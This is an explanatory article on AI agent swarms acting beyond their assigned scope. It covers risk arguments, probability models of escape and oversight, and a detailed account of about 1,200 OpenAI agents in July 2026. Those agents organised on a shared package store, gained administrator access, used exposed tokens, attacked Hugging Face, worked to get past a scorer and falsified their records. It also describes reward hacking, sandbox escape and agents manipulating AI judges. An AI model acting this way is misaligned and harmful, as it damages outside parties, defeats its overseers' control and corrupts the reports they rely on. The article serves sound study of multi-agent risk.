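# AI agent swarms acting beyond their assigned scope: the risk arguments and the evidence

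## Agents, swarms and scope

An AI agent swarm is a group of AI agents that exchange information or divide work among themselves, whether or not anyone intended them to. Companies build swarms mostly for research and programming, because many agents working in parallel can get through more work than one. Swarms have also formed without anyone planning them, and some of their members have done things that no person had assigned or allowed. The subject lies between computer security and AI alignment, the field that studies whether AI systems do what their makers and users intend. Much of the dispute is about why large numbers of agents act outside their instructions. The cause may be the group itself, the single model they are all copies of, or simply the number of attempts.

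### Agents and their copies

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and lets it use them repeatedly. After years of collecting rival definitions, the software developer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on saying that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In each turn of the loop, the model writes a request for an action, such as running a command. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads before writing its next request. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or uses up its budget, which developers usually count in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

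Current models also write out their reasoning in ordinary language between actions. This chain of thought is the best available record of why an agent took a step. According to the *Progress Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that assesses catastrophic risks from AI, the most advanced models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI still relied on such reasoning for hard tasks.

Willison considered adding to his definition of an agent that a user sets the goal, but left this out because in some systems another model sets it. This matters for groups of agents, because one agent can receive its assignment from another without any person having seen it.

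A trained model is a large file of numbers that a company can load onto many machines at once. Each running copy is called an instance. Instances share the same training, but each has its own task and its own history of what it has read and done, and they can exchange information only if some channel connects them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel for one set of cybersecurity tests in July 2026.

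### How groups form

In a group that forms by design, one agent usually leads. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a typical arrangement. A lead agent receives a user's question, makes a plan and uses a dedicated tool to start three to five subagents. Each subagent searches separately, and the lead agent combines their results. In that version, the subagents could not coordinate with one another, and the lead agent could not steer them once they had started. The arrangement outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test of research questions. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives other examples, including Claude Code, a programming tool that hands subtasks to subagents, and Grok 4 Heavy, in which several agents work on the same task in parallel. OpenAI says in its technical report on the July 2026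 incident that it trains its frontier models to communicate through an official collaboration tool, also with a small number of subagents.

Agents can form a group without any plan if several of them can read and change the same resource. OpenAI's agents shared an internal package store, a server from which they installed software. On May 12, 2026, an agent in a training run could not obtain a file that its task depended on, so it left a note in the store asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. Because the store did not keep its users' activity separate, agents could notice one another's package installations even before any of them tried to communicate, as Wijk and colleagues point out. OpenAI found the same sequence elsewhere in training, in which an agent writes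 something into shared infrastructure, often only as an external memory, and a second agent finds it and infers that other agents are present.

### Scope and overreach

An agent's scope consists of its task and its permissions. The task is what someone asked for. The permissions are the methods, systems and data the agent may use for the task, whether an instruction states them or a reasonable person would assume them. The agent's reach is everything its tools and network connections make technically possible. Reach is usually much wider than scope, and much of the difficulty of keeping agents within scope comes from this difference.

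Part of an agent's scope is always unwritten. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the example of "buy me new shoes", an instruction with unstated limits on size, price and delivery time. An agent that follows the instruction literally can violate all of them.

Developers limit what an agent can reach by running it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it away from other systems. Sandboxes are rarely fully sealed, because an agent needs tools to do useful work. OpenAI's sandboxes gave agents a command line, a programming language and the ability to install software, with limits on network access that varied by workload.

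In a small case from the same training experiment, an agent exceeded its permissions without widening its reach. On May 13, 2026, the agent needed the same missing file and had controlled access to the web. After several searches failed, it turned to the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because it reasoned that the exercise might have come from there. It then looked for the file using a Hugging Face user's access token, a string that works like a password. Nobody had given the agent the token, but it was already exposed in public, and the agent broke no barrier to use it. The message board is a similar case, because the agents exchanged messages using shared credentials that OpenAI had issued them for installing packages. By contrast, agents did widen their reach later that month, when they exploited a flaw in the package store to get internet access.

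Overreach is any action outside scope, whatever the motive. METR measures something narrower, how far an agent *knowingly* went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries, and scores deceptiveness separately. METR's measure is better for judging a model's alignment, but the broader definition is better for judging harm, because a server that an agent has broken into is equally compromised whether or not the agent recognised the limit.

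Much known overreach begins as reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing score in a way the task setter did not intend. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not see. It found a way to read the hidden original, copied it, and received a reward, which reinforced the behavior. OpenAI adds that the boundary is hard to draw because developers often want agents to find shortcuts. METR reported that, in the evidence up to June 2026, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them or to appear to have finished. However, it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power.

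### Grades of evidence, and capability against propensity

The evidence on swarms comes in four grades. The first is a projected scenario, an argument about what could happen, such as OpenAI's expectation that human attackers will refine groups of agents and use them against companies. The second is a capability shown in a test where someone tells the system to perform the action, which establishes that it can. The third is behaviour that appears unasked in a test, which is closer to evidence of how a system ordinarily behaves. For instance, one of OpenAI's training tasks required a social media post to carry a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took administrator control of its machine and changed the time from there, and the effects stayed inside the training environment. The fourth is unasked behaviour that affects outside systems, such as the agents' attack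 on Hugging Face in July 2026.

None of these kinds of evidence replaces the others. A real incident proves that the behaviour is possible, but a single incident doesn't show how often it happens, and its conditions may be unusual. OpenAI attributes the July attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Researchers can repeat and vary a test, but its conditions are more artificial. When METR assessed whether agents inside AI companies would attempt harmful actions, it put little weight on synthetic demonstrations of misalignment or on benchmarks of how models tend to behave.

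The grades also mix capability, which is what a system can do when it tries, with propensity, which is how often it does something unasked under stated conditions. A common measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. The time horizon doesn't measure propensity.

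One test cannot properly measure both capability and propensity, because they require opposite conditions. To find the limit of a capability, testers request the behaviour and remove whatever might suppress it; OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. To measure a propensity, testers must leave out the request and reproduce the conditions of normal use. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on those same cybersecurity tasks, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. OpenAI ran this comparison itself, so the size of the drop needs outside confirmation, but the direction is plausible. A weak model that never breaks into a server may simply be unable to, so its clean record does not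 show how a stronger successor would behave. METR treats as a separate question whether an attempt would succeed against the safeguards in place.

Rare behaviour is the hardest to measure. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document released with the model, Anthropic describes an automated audit of around 100,000 queries on about 750 scenarios, and warns that an audit of this size is certain to miss some very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in a million uses, an audit of 100,000 queries has roughly a one in ten chance of finding it, while a hundred million uses would produce it about a hundred times. The model could also often distinguish a test from real use, even when it did not say so. Anthropic thought this made the results look modestly better, and that a model far less aware of testing would have scored only slightly worse.

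### The swarm effect

The swarm effect is the part of an outcome that the same number of isolated agents, with the same total computing budget, would not have produced. If Y is the outcome of interest, N the number of agents and B their combined budget, then

swarm effect = Y(N connected agents, B) − Y(N isolated agents, B).

The outcome may be the number of servers agents entered or the share of agents that left their scope. The difference can be negative because agents also interfere with one another.

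The number of agents alone is therefore not very informative. In a May 2026 remark that Willison filed among his definitions, Boris Mann called the phrase "11 AI agents" meaningless and compared it to having 11 browser tabs. But more agents do make more attempts. If each of N isolated agents independently has a probability p of committing some act of overreach, the chance that at least one commits it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a thousand and a thousand agents, that chance is about 63%, even if the agents never communicate. Something similar happened on July 9, 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and a second agent independently obtained the same access later that night.

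Copies of one model also tend to act alike. In an Anthropic experiment with 30 agents building a game, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. Those agents belonged to one group, so imitation might account for some of the overlap. Imitation is a poorer explanation for why agents in several separate runs of a writing workshop, given no guidance on subject matter, titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". If a hundred agents commit the same violation in the same hour, they may therefore be a hundred copies responding to the same situation. Because copies tend to act alike, the formula above is too generous in assuming independence, and overreach may come in clusters even where the agents don't form a group.

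Computing budget is the easiest confounder to overlook. When Anthropic analysed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and single agents about four times as many. According to the second-hand summary *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*, multi-agent set-ups reached unintended solutions in 0.87% of cases, against 0.24% otherwise, because they used more tokens and so were more likely to encounter leaked material. If that explanation is right, the difference would largely vanish in a comparison at equal token use.

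A test of a permitted activity best illustrates the problem. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They found 266, while agents working separately found 21. But the group used 27 million tokens to the separate agents' 6.5 million, and about half of its finds lay outside the core directories to which Anthropic had confined the others. Within those directories, the two methods seemed to find a similar number of flaws per token. The group did behave differently, with members building tools and specialising, and only 12 flaws turned up under both methods. Anthropic predicts that such coordination will outperform uncoordinated search in future. The experiment doesn't show how much of the group's result came from communication and how much from the freedom to choose where to look.

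Stronger evidence for a swarm effect would be an achievement that isolated agents could not reach at any budget. Wijk and colleagues think the July incident contained some evidence of this kind. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to give other agents information, which an isolated agent would have no reason to do. They concede that without further experiments it is hard to know how difficult the group's milestones were, or how much the coordination helped the agents rather than distracted them.

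In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart organised themselves on a message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI calls this the first known case of an agent collective acting offensively without authorization. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

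## Why more agents could mean more overreach: the theoretical arguments

Well before July 2026, researchers had argued that a group of AI systems could cause harm that none of its members would cause alone. Applied to overreach, their reasoning and that of later writers gives five reasons why more agents could mean more of it. More agents make more attempts. They can pool their discoveries and budgets. A goal can spread from one agent to others. The limits on a task can get lost as agents delegate it. People's capacity to supervise does not grow with the number of agents. These mechanisms are plausible in principle, so the dispute is mainly about how strong they are and what counteracts them.

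### Early accounts of group failure

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same outcome regardless of which agents carry out the steps. Its example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than keeping one person away.

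Critch's main scenario, the Production Web, applies this to an economy in which companies automate their management to keep up with competitors. The automated companies trade more and more with one another and eventually exhaust resources that people need to survive. Critch varies which jobs disappear first and whether the banks adapt, but the ending stays the same because competitive pressure drives every version. He infers that aligning or shutting down one system may not be enough.

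One reply is that these companies' AI systems are misaligned in the ordinary sense, because a system that faithfully served the owners would warn them of the danger and keep resources for their use. The scenario therefore depends on competition so strong that the owners give up control, which Critch makes plausible but does not prove. It also involves a whole economy, so it is only a loose guide to a thousand copies of one model on one company's servers. Still, it suggests that stopping one agent may achieve little if another can take over its role.

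*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies group failures by whether the agents share goals and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate even though all could gain. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete, as companies do when they fix prices. A swarm that exceeds its assigned scope fits collusion best, but only loosely, because its members need not be competitors.

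The same work lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

- information asymmetries, where agents know different things;
- network effects, where small changes to agents or their links alter the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures, where training or customers' choices favour undesirable behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics, where agents' reactions to one another form feedback loops;
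- problems of commitment and trust;
- emergent agency, where a group has abilities or goals that its members lack;
- multi-agent security, which covers new ways for groups to attack and to come under attack.

Hammond and colleagues leave out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one system.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that humans can routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of weaker agents with complementary skills. One agent might gather documents, for example, while another extracts figures and a third analyses them. Most safety work instead assumes a single powerful model. If AGI did emerge from a group, safety tests on each agent alone could miss the point at which the group became dangerous. Tomašev and colleagues present this as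 a hypothesis about large future networks, and expect high deployment costs to delay it.

### More attempts

The simplest argument holds even if the agents never communicate and adding more doesn't change how any of them behaves. It uses the formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is now each agent's chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If p is one in 1,000, the chance of at least one escape is about 1% for 10 agents, 10% for 100, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.9% for 10,000. A developer who sees no escape in a test of 10 agents therefore has very little evidence about whether one would occur among 10,000.

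This formula covers only the first escape. Among 1,000 isolated agents, one escapes on average. If an agent that finds a way out tells the rest and they all follow, the chance of any escape is still 63%, but the average number of escapes rises to 632. If only a tenth of the others follow, the average is about 64. In this simple case, communication makes a breach larger but no more likely.

Copies of one model complicate the calculation because they may succeed or fail together. If all 1,000 always did the same thing, the chance of any escape would drop to 0.1%, the same as for one agent, but any escape would involve all of them. Partial correlation gives results in between.

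| 1,000 agents, p = 1 in 1,000 | Chance that any gets out | Average number out | Average number out if any gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated, independent | 63% | 1 | 1.6 |
| Isolated, correlation 0.01 | 21% | 1 | 5 |
| Isolated, correlation 0.1 | 4% | 1 | 24 |
| Isolated, all act alike | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |
| Connected, a tenth of the others follow | 63% | 64 | 101 |
| Connected, all follow | 63% | 632 | 1,000 |

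The two rows with partial correlation use the beta-binomial model, which lets p vary between batches of agents while keeping its average the same. Hundreds of agents can leave their sandboxes at once through either correlation or communication, so the number that leave doesn't by itself show that they cooperated.

Correlation also lowers the risk less when a company runs many different tasks. If 1,000 agents work on 100 tasks, and only the ten copies on each task act alike, there are in effect 100 independent attempts. The chance of at least one escape is then about 10%.

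The weakest premise is that p stays fixed and nothing else grows with the number of agents. A developer can lower p by closing a hole after the first escape. Adding agents also adds chances that one will report a breach. If 1,000 agents saw a breach and each independently had a one in a hundred chance of alerting a person, at least one would almost certainly do so. But somebody has to read the alert in time, and if the agents were copies that shared a disposition to keep quiet, a thousand of them would be little more likely than one to raise an alert.

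### Pooled discoveries and budgets

When a breach takes several steps, communication between agents can make it more likely. Suppose a breach requires finding three parts, and each agent has a 1% chance of discovering any given part. An isolated agent has a one-in-a-million chance of finding all three, so the chance that any of 1,000 isolated agents does so is about 0.1%. If the same number of agents, with the same total budget, share every discovery, the group needs to find each part only once, and its chance of finding all three is about 99.99%.

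Tomašev and colleagues give reasons to expect AI agents to be good at such sharing. Agents can exchange information faster than people can, copies of one model may have fewer conflicting aims, and a coordinating agent could in principle deal with every member directly, without layers of management. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which single models produced a certain kind of vulnerable code in less than 3% of attempts, while a capable model with its safeguards intact and a weaker one without them together succeeded in 43%. An adversary divided the work between the two models, so the result is evidence that abilities combine, but the experiment did not test whether agents would combine them unasked.

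A cap on each agent's tokens limits how long it can work on an obstacle, but a group can also combine its agents' budgets to work on the same one. This requires some agents to work on something that does not advance their own tasks. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, points out that OpenAI's agents weighed whether to do this in July.

The three-part calculation is far too favourable to the group, because it assumes that sharing uses no tokens and introduces no errors. If each agent reads one message from every other, 10 agents do 90 readings and 1,000 agents do 999,000, and every reading uses tokens. False discoveries also spread as easily as true ones. Agents may even fail to coordinate when they share a goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules,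 which require drivers to pull over to the opposite side. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without this training. These were old models that had no chance to agree on a rule first, and better communication should prevent many such failures.

Similar agents may also have little distinct information to combine. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of a model trading in a market made no better forecasts than one copy working alone. Tests of agent groups have found both gains and losses.

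### Goals that spread between agents

An agent that adopts an aim outside its scope may pass it on to other agents, and the aim then spreads according to the same mathematics as an epidemic. Let R be the average number of other agents that each converted agent converts. If R is 0.9, one converted agent leads to a total of about ten before the spread stops. If R is 2, the total passes 1,000 after nine rounds and a million after nineteen, provided enough unconverted agents remain. R is the number of agents that read a message multiplied by the share that act on it. If ten agents read each message, cutting that share from 15% to 8% lowers R from 1.5 to 0.8, so the spread eventually stops.

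Content has spread this way in deliberate attacks. Hammond and colleagues describe a study in which researchers planted a single manipulated image in a network of up to a million agents. The image's instructions spread through the agents' ordinary exchanges and could compromise the whole network in a number of steps that grew only logarithmically with its size. However, the image was designed to override the agents' safeguards, and an agent that merely proposes a bad idea to its peers has no such advantage.

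A group might also pursue a goal that none of its members holds. Hammond and colleagues compare this to termites, because it is useful to describe a colony, but not any one termite, as trying to build a mound. They call the possibility speculative for AI, and as of February 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced agents.

The argument is hard to apply because agents can share an aim without having passed it to one another. Copies with the same training, stuck on the same task, may reach the same idea separately, and a message may then give them only information. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents shared a model and a predicament as well as a message board. Agents can also refuse requests. The experimental design of *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) lets an agent refuse another agent's instruction, carry out part of it or carry out all of it. Copies would tend to refuse the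 same requests, though, so a request that persuades one copy may persuade most of them.

### Constraints lost in delegation

When a person attaches conditions to a request, each agent that restates the request to another may drop a condition. If every hand-off preserves a constraint with probability s, the constraint survives k hand-offs with probability s^k. If s is 0.98, it survives 10 hand-offs 82% of the time and 30 hand-offs 55% of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same formula with a 3% loss per step, which adds up to about 14% over five steps and 26% over ten, and compares the effect to the drawbacks of hierarchy in human organisations.

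Text can lose content when it is restated repeatedly. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and the share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If the loss were constant, each rewrite would have cut the share by roughly 6%. This figure is a poor estimate for current agents passing on a clear prohibition, because the model is old and changing the style makes omissions more likely.

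Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *MasDrift*, giving agents 600 office tasks with no attacker involved. Each task combined permitted work with actions the user had reserved. For example, the agents could check and prepare supplier payments, but not issue them before the user approved. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. Groups under one level of supervisors did so in 2.7%, and groups under three levels in 19.8%. If each level added the same independent risk, three levels would give only about 8%. But the deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more hand-offs, so depth alone may not account for the rise.

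In the same test, networks of two, four or eight equal agents took reserved actions in only 0.6 to 0.8% of tasks, though they completed fewer tasks than the hierarchies (86% against 97%). How the agents were connected mattered more than their number, which counts against any general rule that more agents mean more overreach.

The agents' strength also matters. In a smaller comparison by Xu and colleagues, a strong lead agent with weaker subordinates took reserved actions in 12.5% of tasks, compared with 0.6% when all the agents were strong. They attribute the failures to coordination rather than to the strength of the model, but this comparison suggests both contribute. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) found a similar pattern for factual errors. Delegating to an equally strong agent added no errors, and the harm grew as the subordinate became weaker.

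The formula's most doubtful assumption is that every loss is permanent. An agent that rereads the original request can recover a constraint that an earlier agent dropped. If each hand-off loses an intact constraint 2% of the time and restores a lost one 20% of the time, the chance that the constraint is intact levels off at about 91%, however long the chain. Xu and colleagues tested a stronger remedy, checking every action against the user's original request. This reduced unauthorised actions with every set of models and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. They also tried passing a progressively narrower set of permissions down the chain, which is close to what *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends. This blocked so much legitimate work that task completion fell by up to 36 percentage points.

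*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) found that even where authorisation checks sharply reduced forbidden actions, the record handed to the next agent stayed degraded. A single agent on a long task may face much the same problem, because constraints can be lost without a second agent. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) cites work in which constraints disappeared when a system condensed its context (the text it was working from), and in which a separate channel for constraints restored them.

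### Oversight that does not grow with the group

A person can review only a limited number of actions a day, so adding agents increases the number of violations that occur before the reviewer sees one. If a reviewer checks 200 actions a day at random and one action in 1,000 is outside scope, the reviewer has an 18% chance of seeing a violation on any given day and sees the first after five or six days on average, however many agents there are. If each agent takes 100 actions a day, ten agents will have committed about five violations by then, and a thousand agents about 550.

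Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents may interact with one another far more often than human overseers can follow, and that a capable group might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate its human reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that even one agent is hard to supervise, because it produces a large and varied stream of information that its supervisor has to follow while resisting several cognitive biases. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that an emergency stop or a rollback may come too late for irreversible actions, and that close supervision removes much of the reason for using agents.

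Developers can use agents to check other agents and add more checkers as the group grows, whereas the arguments so far treat oversight as a human task. Extra checkers help more when they miss different violations. If five checkers each miss 10% of violations independently, all five will miss the same violation only once in 100,000 cases. If half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot shared by all five, they will all miss 5% of violations, which is 5,000 times as many.

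Programming tests suggest that shared failures are common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites work on 224 problems in which a majority vote among five programs by different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared versions of one program that agents wrote in different languages. In 81 of the 146 pairs for which a correlation existed, the two versions failed in exactly the same cases. Buying models from several companies is only a partial remedy, since *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that a failure shared by all the checkers looks like agreement to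 a human supervisor.

Agents may also try to manipulate the AI models that check their work. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on documents describing how to manipulate other language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score highly, without asking it to manipulate anyone. It tried to manipulate the judge in 4% of cases when it had been led to expect an AI judge, and never when it expected a human one.

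A group of agents may be easier to supervise than a single system in one respect. Tomašev and colleagues argue that exchanges between agents happen outside the models, where overseers can record and restrict them, whereas the internal workings of one powerful model are hard to read. This advantage disappears when agents communicate through a channel that overseers don't know about. Their proposal to use several layers of defence works only if the layers mostly fail for different reasons.

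### The missing values: p and the correlation

None of these arguments gives a value for p, and there is no reason to expect a single value. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) replace p with a separate probability for each request. The chance of at least one failure among n requests is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and a few requests with unusually high probabilities often account for most of the risk. They sample many answers to each request in a small test and use the results to estimate how high the worst probabilities will be in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

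That is impressive for events too rare to appear in an ordinary test, but a factor of ten matters a great deal here. With 1,000 independent agents, a p of one in 10,000 gives a 10% chance of at least one escape, and a p of one in 100 makes an escape almost certain. The method also requires test requests that resemble those in actual use. Agents' surroundings can change p by more than this margin of error. OpenAI's own comparison showed a drop of more than a hundredfold.

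The correlation is no better known. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* measured a correlation of 0.68 between the forecasting errors of copies of one model, and 0.40 between those of different models. At 0.68, ten copies provide about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. But those copies answered identical questions, while agents in a swarm may have different tasks and histories. Decisions to leave a sandbox may also be more or less correlated than forecasting errors.

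Even a very large incident cannot determine both values. If several hundred agents out of 1,200 leave their scope together, p may be high, or it may be low and the copies may all have responded to the same rare situation. To tell these apart, researchers would have to run many separate batches of agents and count how often a whole batch stays within scope.

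## What 1,200 OpenAI agents did in July 2026

The July 2026 incident began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to exploit a specified vulnerability in a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. The roughly 1,200 agents that formed the message board were taking this test, and the 700 or so that attacked Hugging Face did so mostly to learn how the scoring worked.

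On August 26, 2026, OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues published separate accounts that largely agree on the order of events. OpenAI's account covers April to late July and describes the break-ins in more technical detail. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' messages and reasoning, and focus on July 7 to 13.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents in the package store |
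| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the store |
| July 4–6 | Agents' activity makes the store unavailable; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | An agent starts the main message board |
| July 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face credentials and shares them |
| July 11 | Hundreds of agents join the attack on Hugging Face |
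| July 12 | Most agents on the board stop running early in the morning |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out |
| July 19 | Agents take over parts of OpenAI's own research systems and trigger an alert |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its agents' role |

### Before the tests restarted

The earliest file that OpenAI has traced to an agent appeared in the store on April 20. On May 8, an agent with a spreadsheet task could not open the online documents it needed. It tried to reach the internet through the store, failed, and left a file there by accident. Four days later another agent left the note that grew into the first message board. By May 26, agents were reaching the internet through the store, partly by using information they had exchanged on the board. Around that time an OpenAI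 team noticed some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the board.

Also on May 26, about six weeks before the July attack, agents with controlled web access found six exposed Hugging Face user tokens. The agents used the tokens to create a repository and a small relay for web traffic on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the two incidents.

On June 26, during an earlier run of ExploitGym, agents exploited a flaw in the store to turn the ordinary credentials OpenAI had given them into administrator credentials. They created administrator accounts, and by June 29 they could run their own commands inside the store. A monitoring tool had flagged unusual network scanning on June 27. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

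The agents continued for another week, until the volume of their activity made the store unavailable late on July 4. Responders then found the unauthorised accounts and took the store offline. By July 6 OpenAI had put a rebuilt store into service without the old messages and had blocked the route to administrator access. However, the leaders responsible for incident response were not yet aware of the message board or its significance. The agents in the next tests again shared a single store.

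### The main message board

OpenAI resumed testing on July 7, and some of the tens of thousands of agents it launched had budgets large enough to run for days. Shortly after midnight on July 8, agents reached a public bug-tracking page on the internet. By late afternoon, agents were leaving messages in the rebuilt store, this time as the names of folders. At about 23:00, another agent, unaware of those messages, concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas in a different part of the store. This agent later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. Other agents found the request, and 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours.

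Within the first hour, one agent suggested that ExploitGym generated its flags by a formula that agents could work out for themselves. Another later confirmed this by extracting a real flag and comparing it with the calculated one. The agents could now produce the correct flag for any of their tasks without using the specified vulnerability. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag. Much of what the group did over the next four days was an attempt to get past this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the calculated flags.

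On July 9, agents broke into a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company. The application required no login, and the agents did not compromise Modal's own platform. They could already reach the internet through the store, but the application gave them a more convenient route, and they later used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face.

By the end of July 13, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board. They shared information or ideas in about 37,000 of the messages and asked questions or made requests in about 19,000. Only a small share, fewer than 4,000, dealt mainly with coordination.

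OpenAI had launched "tens of thousands" of agents, which implies at least 20,000, so the 1,200 on the board made up at most about 6% of the total, and the 700 attackers at most 3.5%. Most of the tasks discussed on the board had never been solved by any model. Among the agents that Wijk and colleagues could match to the board, 1,074 ran on the internal research model and 122 on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. These shares do not show which model's agents were more likely to join, because that also depends on how many agents OpenAI had launched on each model.

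### How the agents organised themselves

About ten hours after the board began, an agent joined with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and let it take over the research. The new agent became the board's most important coordinator in the days before the attack and sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about 20% of all assignments on July 9, about 5% by July 11, and roughly 10% over its active periods. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with the coordinator.

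The coordinator had considerable influence for one agent among hundreds, but far from complete control. Agents also chose their own work, joined projects already under way, and formed teams with others that had the same task. The coordinator's assignments served three main plans: replacing the target programs with easier ones, interfering with the scorer, and falsifying the agents' own records. Agents managed to falsify their records on a small scale in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

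Agents named an owner for some shared resources and used words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to avoid damaging one another's work. In one case, a modified target program disappeared from the store while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to upload it because the team had agreed that only the owner should. The teammate looked up what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when no one vetoed it. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate.

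A veto could also stop an action against outsiders. One agent found that it could send email from the hacked application on Modal. It considered asking a researcher for access to a private dataset, and asked the board for consent. An agent called 38148c objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that found the Hugging Face credentials was also called 38148c.

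The agents changed how they communicated as the board grew. The earliest known mailbox, a folder for messages to one agent, dates from the evening of July 9, and no one ever used it. About five hours later, another agent set one up, apparently independently, because the board's main list had become too long. Other agents copied the idea, and one mailbox eventually held 124 entries. By July 13, agents had used mailboxes for about 19,500 messages.

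Digital signatures came much later and remained rare. On July 13 an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically so others could check who sent them. At least 19 agents published keys, but they sent only 429 signed messages, fewer than 1% of the total. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

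#### Agents that gave up their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could crash the agent running them or ruin its chance of completing its task, so the coordinator told certain agents to act as recruiters. They tried to persuade agents with little budget left to take the risk. One recruit agreed, then tried to postpone its experiment by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the recruit had already spoiled its own chance of passing and that the result could "save hundreds". The recruit's reasoning suggests that it gave in, but Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

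Recruiters also approached agents with much more to lose. One still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it, but it eventually agreed because it had seen its flag by a forbidden route and believed the scorer would fail it anyway. Other agents refused such risks. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting its task, because it judged that the risk to itself outweighed the benefit to the group.

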